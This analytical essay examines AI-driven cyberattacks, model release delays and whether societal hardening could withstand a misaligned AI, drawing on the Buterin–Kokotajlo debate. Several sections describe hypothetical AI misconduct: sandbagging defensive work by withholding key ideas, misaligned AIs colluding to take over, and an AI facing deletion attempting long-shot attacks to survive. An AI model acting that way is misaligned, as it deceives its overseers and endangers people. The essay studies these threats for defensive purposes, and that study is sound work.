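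PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October for versions 8.2 and later, but for three older versions they published only changes to the source code. GitLab's *Kritische Lücke PHP2Shell* (2026) lists which Linux suppliers had turned these changes into ready-made updates by the next day. Some old editions will never get an update.

Open models' lag behind closed ones seems to have limited the damage. An attack built for one server rarely works on another, so attackers have to adapt it each time. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that frontier models adapted the attack in hours and that the open models it tested couldn't adapt it at all. By early November there had been many attempts but few confirmed break-ins. The clearest was a campaign that took over 24 firewalls. Hacktron sells security tools, and its test covers only one pair of flaws, but this is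 the kind of benefit a lead of a few months should bring.

Attackers may not have first learned of the flaws from the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the public announcement, and says it is unclear how the attacker knew about them. Somebody else may have found the flaws independently, in which case the defenders were only just in time.

### What delays did to the window

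A delay gives defenders more time to harden systems only if they can use the capability in the meantime. Organisations inside Glasswing could still use Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it from others. But the suspension of Fable 5 gave no extra time to defenders who had been using that model, because they lost access to it while Z.ai continued its work.

Z.ai's two-week delay added about a tenth to the 143 days, and during it the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Two weeks is long enough to search a program for flaws and perhaps patch them, but a typical organisation needs 43 days just to install a patch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary precaution with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. An open-weight developer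 can't do that, so the length of the initial delay is the main thing it controls. A two-month delay would have covered the 43 days.

Pausing the training of a new model, by contrast, gives maintainers time to deal with flaws that existing models have already found. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic for that time. But if competitors keep going, the careful developer loses part of its lead, and defenders have less time with the next model before others match it. Competitors that depend on distillation would slow down too, since they would have no stronger model to copy. A pause by one careful company is therefore safer when its closest rivals are imitators than when one of them can reach the next capability alone.

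## Would a hardened world withstand a misaligned system?

Defences that arrive in time could still fail against a system cleverer than whoever built them. Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about this publicly in July 2025 while discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues had published that April. In its worse ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races a Chinese rival and ends up with a superintelligent AI that it wrongly believes is aligned. The American and Chinese AIs make a deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers the land with factories and in mid-2030 kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens.

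Buterin thinks a hostile AI would be far from certain to take over through pathogens, hacking or persuasion if people used the same advanced technology to defend themselves. His biological defences, such as filters, lamps and constant sequencing, work only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security. The AI must also be unable to hack every region's defences at once, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

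Buterin expects defenders to beat hackers in the end, because developers with the best tools could find every flaw before they release a program. He allows for two exceptions: programs whose purpose is hard to state precisely, and programs that nobody thinks worth securing. He says neither applies to software that keeps people alive. He also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

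His evidence that software is heading this way is thin. It is a chart of falling bug rates from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. The argument about superintelligence is better, but it only covers software that somebody replaces. People's lives also depend on equipment such as a water plant's old controller, and its flaws will remain until the owner replaces it.

Buterin wants to counter persuasion with less centralised media and a personal AI on each user's own device that warns of manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person assisted by an AI only slightly less capable than itself. He accepts that universal adoption would take too long, so politicians, civil servants and key programmers might have to be the first adopters.

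Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost of the essay with comments, asks who would build the analyser. In his scenario, nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and OpenBrain's only close rival also has a misaligned AI. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that chatbots have drawn some people into delusions, and asked where the AI is that talks them out again and why nobody built it beforehand. His example suggests that defences won't appear just because AI is improving, though one missing product doesn't show that defence is impossible.

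### Is a six-month lead decisive?

Kokotajlo agrees with the essay that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, and could prepare countermeasures quickly enough. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, because the leading companies will have absorbed or crushed their competitors. If aligned AIs do exist but trail by six months, he fears they will lose, because the stronger system might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures.

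He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would still need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is progressing. At the rate Lyptus measured for cyber tasks, six months roughly doubles the length of task a system can handle. If AI begins to automate its own development and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead brings six doublings, a factor of 64. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from human-expert level to superintelligence within a year, so six months covers much of that progress. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, likewise depends more on the speed of this transition than on the year it starts.

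Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could accelerate its own progress, replied to Kokotajlo that six months "seems fine". He argued that rolling out physical infrastructure widely would take years, and so would a takeover. Whether he is right depends on how long the AI needs. In the earlier example, 1,000 crews could fit germicidal lamps in a million rooms in about two years. If a hostile AI needs two years to build a robot army and the crews start six months after it does, they will have fitted three-quarters of the rooms by the time the army is ready. If the AI needs only four months to have a pathogen made, the crews won't have started by then.

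Davidson's reply therefore holds for an attacker that needs factories, but not for one that needs only a laboratory. However, installing lamps does not require a superintelligence, so governments could remove this part of the lag by starting to install them before either system exists.

Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving a first strike from winning the war that follows. France might have a power grid that no AI can hack, but it would still face robots and drones built by the combined American and Chinese economies. Buterin aims only to deter an attack by making partial failure likely.

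Whether hardening would deter a misaligned AI depends on what the AI stands to lose. If it values its present position half as much as control of the world, and would lose everything if it failed, attacking makes sense only if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. An AI that expects its developer to delete it next month has nothing to lose, so a 1 per cent chance might be enough. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin make this point in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*. They think early misaligned systems may try long shots, such as mass cyberattacks or blackmail, instead of waiting until they are sure to win. Hardening would make those attempts less likely to succeed but wouldn't deter them.

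### Routes that nobody planned for

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks Buterin is answering the wrong question by showing how people could reduce the harm from each weapon in the scenario. Demski says a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan people can come up with.

The list has at least one obvious gap, which is nuclear war. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's essay, called nuclear weapons the gun that humanity has pointed at its own head. Air filters would not stop an AI that could provoke a war between nuclear powers.

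Demski's objection is strongest against defences that look for known threats, such as screening DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. It is weaker against defences that cover a whole class of attack, such as air filters and proofs about code. Almost any plan for taking over the world requires computers, materials, and people or machines to do the work. Making those harder to seize would hinder even plans that nobody has imagined, though no one can say by how much.

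Kokotajlo says that a misaligned AI trusted by its company and its government would be the more skilled player and also have "the better hand of cards". Hardening can change only the cards, not the skill of the players. It is still worth doing because better players sometimes lose with bad hands, but it helps less as the gap in skill grows.

### Barriers and alternative routes

Some of this disagreement is about arithmetic. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent barriers, each of which stops 80 per cent of attempts. The share that gets through all three is

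0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Barten and Martin call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but another slice usually covers them. Now add a 10 per cent chance that a single cause disables all three barriers, such as a stolen administrator's password. The attacker's chance becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107, or about 11 per cent

The calculation changes again if the attacker has several routes and needs only one to work. With three independent routes that each succeed 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Under Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem", attackers break the entire defence if they can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know which domains are sufficient. Barten and Martin admit that this is unclear, though they think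 the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon plausibly qualifies.

The table combines barriers and routes. In its last row, the common cause disables every barrier on every route.

| Defences | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| Three barriers, each stopping 80 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance of a shared failure | 11 per cent |
| Barriers improved to 90 per cent, same chance of a shared failure | 10 per cent |
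| Barriers left at 80 per cent, chance of a shared failure halved | 6 per cent |
| Three routes, each with three 80 per cent barriers | 2.4 per cent |
| The same, with a 10 per cent chance of a shared failure | 12 per cent |

If all the barriers could fail together, halving the chance of that happening nearly halves the danger, while halving each barrier's separate chance of failing hardly helps. It is therefore better for different companies to build the defences with different AI models than for one excellent company to build them all.

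Buterin imagines separate local authorities running layers of protection that fail independently, which is close to the first row. Kokotajlo expects one trusted AI to have built, bought or corrupted most of the layers, so for him most of the risk comes from the layers failing together. Demski's objection adds routes of attack that no layer covers. None of them offers measured probabilities, and the figures here are only illustrative, but the probability that the layers fail together is the number most worth debating.

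### Defenders have to obey the law

An offensive AI can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. Barten and Martin point out that an aligned AI can't use the same methods, because its owner is legally responsible for what it does. They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take.

| Form | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Private security company | Can do little outside its clients' own systems |
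| Police | Can act only after someone breaks a law, and only on its own territory |
| Army | Usually can't act against its own citizens; action abroad may start a war |
| Security service | Can act secretly, but discovery may lead to escalation |
| Adviser to a head of government, or the government itself | Bound by the constitution; may need a democratic mandate |

If an AI could take over without breaking any law, for example by manipulating people, the police could not stop it. But a defender that stays within the law may gain legitimate funding, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side gains more overall.

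The law restricts pursuing an attacker much more than it restricts hardening. A company may patch its own servers and fit lamps in its own offices, but it generally may not enter a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI hiding there. This supports Buterin's preference for what he calls armouring the sheep over hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is feasible, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. The law also prevents some hardening, since nobody may patch a neglected home router without its owner's permission.

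Waiting for permission is especially dangerous when attacks are fast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks" that compromise systems before any human defender can respond. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI in charge of military cyber defence might interpret its mandate broadly and launch pre-emptive attacks on any system it considered hostile. Authorizing a few reversible steps in advance, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, would avoid most of the delay at much less risk.

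### Can people trust the AI that builds the defences?

A misaligned AI that works for the defenders could cause several barriers to fail at once. It might do this without refusing any task or obviously sabotaging anything, by doing the important work badly.

Kokotajlo thinks this would be easy to hide. OpenBrain's AI could run many impressive defensive projects while omitting the ones that would stop its own takeover. He compares this to OpenAI's conduct today. If its leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrated power, he says, they would be pioneering better corporate governance and lobbying to make it compulsory. They aren't, but people don't treat this as proof of bad intent because there is no consensus about what the company should be doing.

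Davidson is more optimistic. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. He admits that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it's unclear how much doing so would help.

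Davidson's test would usually catch an AI that withheld good ideas carelessly. If it withheld five and the experts had an independent 30 per cent chance of thinking of each, they would find at least one 83 per cent of the time. A cleverer AI would withhold only the ideas it expected the experts to miss. An honest AI would also miss some good ideas, so one omission would prove little. Training against omissions might also teach a dishonest AI to choose more carefully which ideas to withhold.

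The disagreement narrowed by the end. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, said that OpenAI would respond if nearly all of civil society and the US government pressed it to change. He thought a company's power over its own AI was more like that combined pressure than like the influence of a few campaigners. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff were all committed to defence and distrusted their AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted their AI and worried instead about China and terrorists.

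Such leaders might not stay suspicious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that apparent success at alignment could make governments and companies complacent. It adds that an AI that really is aligned may not stay that way if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

Defenders can avoid some of this problem by choosing work they can check without trusting the AI that did it. The table orders work roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

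| Defence | How people can check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and respirators | Measure the particles that get through | Little, if the testers choose the particles |
| Offline backups, separated networks | Restore the data; try to cross the division | A connection that the testers don't know about |
| Verified code | Run the proof through independent checkers | A requirement missing from the specification |
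| DNA screening | Send disguised test orders | A danger that only the AI recognises |
| Vaccines | Test them on volunteers | Weak protection against a strain the AI has in reserve |
| Searches for software flaws | Search again with a different model | Flaws that both models overlook or conceal |
| Advice on what to defend | Compare it with experts' advice | Ideas that no expert would have had |

The commenter Viliam suggested that an AI could design a deadly virus and supply filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be difficult with an ordinary filter, which doesn't distinguish between two viruses carried in droplets of the same size. An AI could leave that kind of gap much more easily in a vaccine or screening software.

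Independent AIs could check work that people can't. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, describes Kokotajlo's proposal to have separately trained AIs monitor one another while adversarial teams test the arrangement. But Demski cautions in his comment that even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods and data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

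Misaligned AIs might also cooperate. Finnveden expects that several misaligned superintelligences could overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that people could pay one of them to inform on the others, and that legal institutions would make a human promise of payment more credible than one from an AI planning to break the law. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He said that at some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't judge which AI was telling the truth. Rewarding informers therefore looks most useful early on, while people can still verify what the informers say.

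### A person misusing AI

Hardening is most likely to work against criminals and terrorists who use AI, because defenders usually have better models, more money and the law on their side. Even Kokotajlo, who thinks AI will more likely than not escape human control if the present race continues, is mostly not worried about misuse by such groups. To counter them, he supports "defensive accelerationism" and models that refuse dangerous requests and have private weights. Buterin also supports building defences, but is wary of the view that open-weight models are bad, because he wants others to be able to keep up with the leading developer.

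He makes an exception for bioweapons, where a single terrorist with a good pathogen might defeat a much larger defensive effort. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost all AI experts asked about their biggest worry name a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop, though Axios calls this plausible, not likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also notes that developing AI for defence can speed up offensive capabilities. Hardening could therefore prevent most of the harm from software attacks by weak groups, but against a pathogen it is more likely to reduce the number of deaths than to prevent the attack.

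The person misusing AI could also control the best system. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AI pursues human goals, and that anyone with a near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any technology gives people today. Patches and lamps offer little protection from a government or company that can order people to remove them. Buterin proposes local control of security to address this case, and Kokotajlo's plan would also spread AI among several companies and countries.

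### A misaligned system near human level

A misaligned system of roughly human ability would have to use the weak passwords, known flaws and careless permissions that the agents exploited in 2026, because it can't count on inventing an attack that nobody has thought of. Defenders already know how to fix those weaknesses. The system would also need to avoid notice, since people could still shut it down.

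This makes detection as important as prevention. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and that defenders detect and stop the attacker after a failed attempt with probability *d*. If the attacker keeps trying until one side wins,

chance that the attacker succeeds = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

With the three barriers from before, *s* is 0.8 per cent. If nobody noticed the failures, the attacker would eventually get in. If defenders catch the attacker after one failure in ten, its chance of getting in falls to about 7 per cent, and if they catch it after half of its failures, to less than 2 per cent. Hugging Face's monitoring raised the alarm in July 2026, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached after its models' intrusions had not noticed them.

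Hardening could therefore defeat attempts at which a near-human system would otherwise probably succeed. The failed attempts would serve as warnings, as long as somebody is watching and acts on what they see. Herd calls such defences a stopgap that provides months to years of improved safety, and thinks they might be crucial to getting through that period. Developers could use that time to find out why the system went wrong before they train a stronger one.

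### A system far beyond human level

Nobody has given a good reason to expect hardening to hold against a system far more capable than any aligned one. Herd thinks it would not work against an AI that can innovate and plan at a truly superhuman level. Buterin himself says defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Physical defences would still make some plans slower or more expensive, and a correct proof would remain correct, but such a system could probably find a way around them or persuade people to let it in.

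*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, even if it were vastly stronger than humanity. It considers whether people could impose credible sanctions on the AI, whether the AI would have to compete with rivals for what humans produce, and whether it would have a long-term stake in humanity's future. The worst case is a powerful system with no such stake. Hardening might help people stay able to impose sanctions for longer, but it can't give an AI a reason to value people.

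Buterin and Kokotajlo both want to prevent this kind of gap. Buterin thinks slowing superintelligence development is still good, and suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to do it. *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in 2026, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even this plan carries roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.
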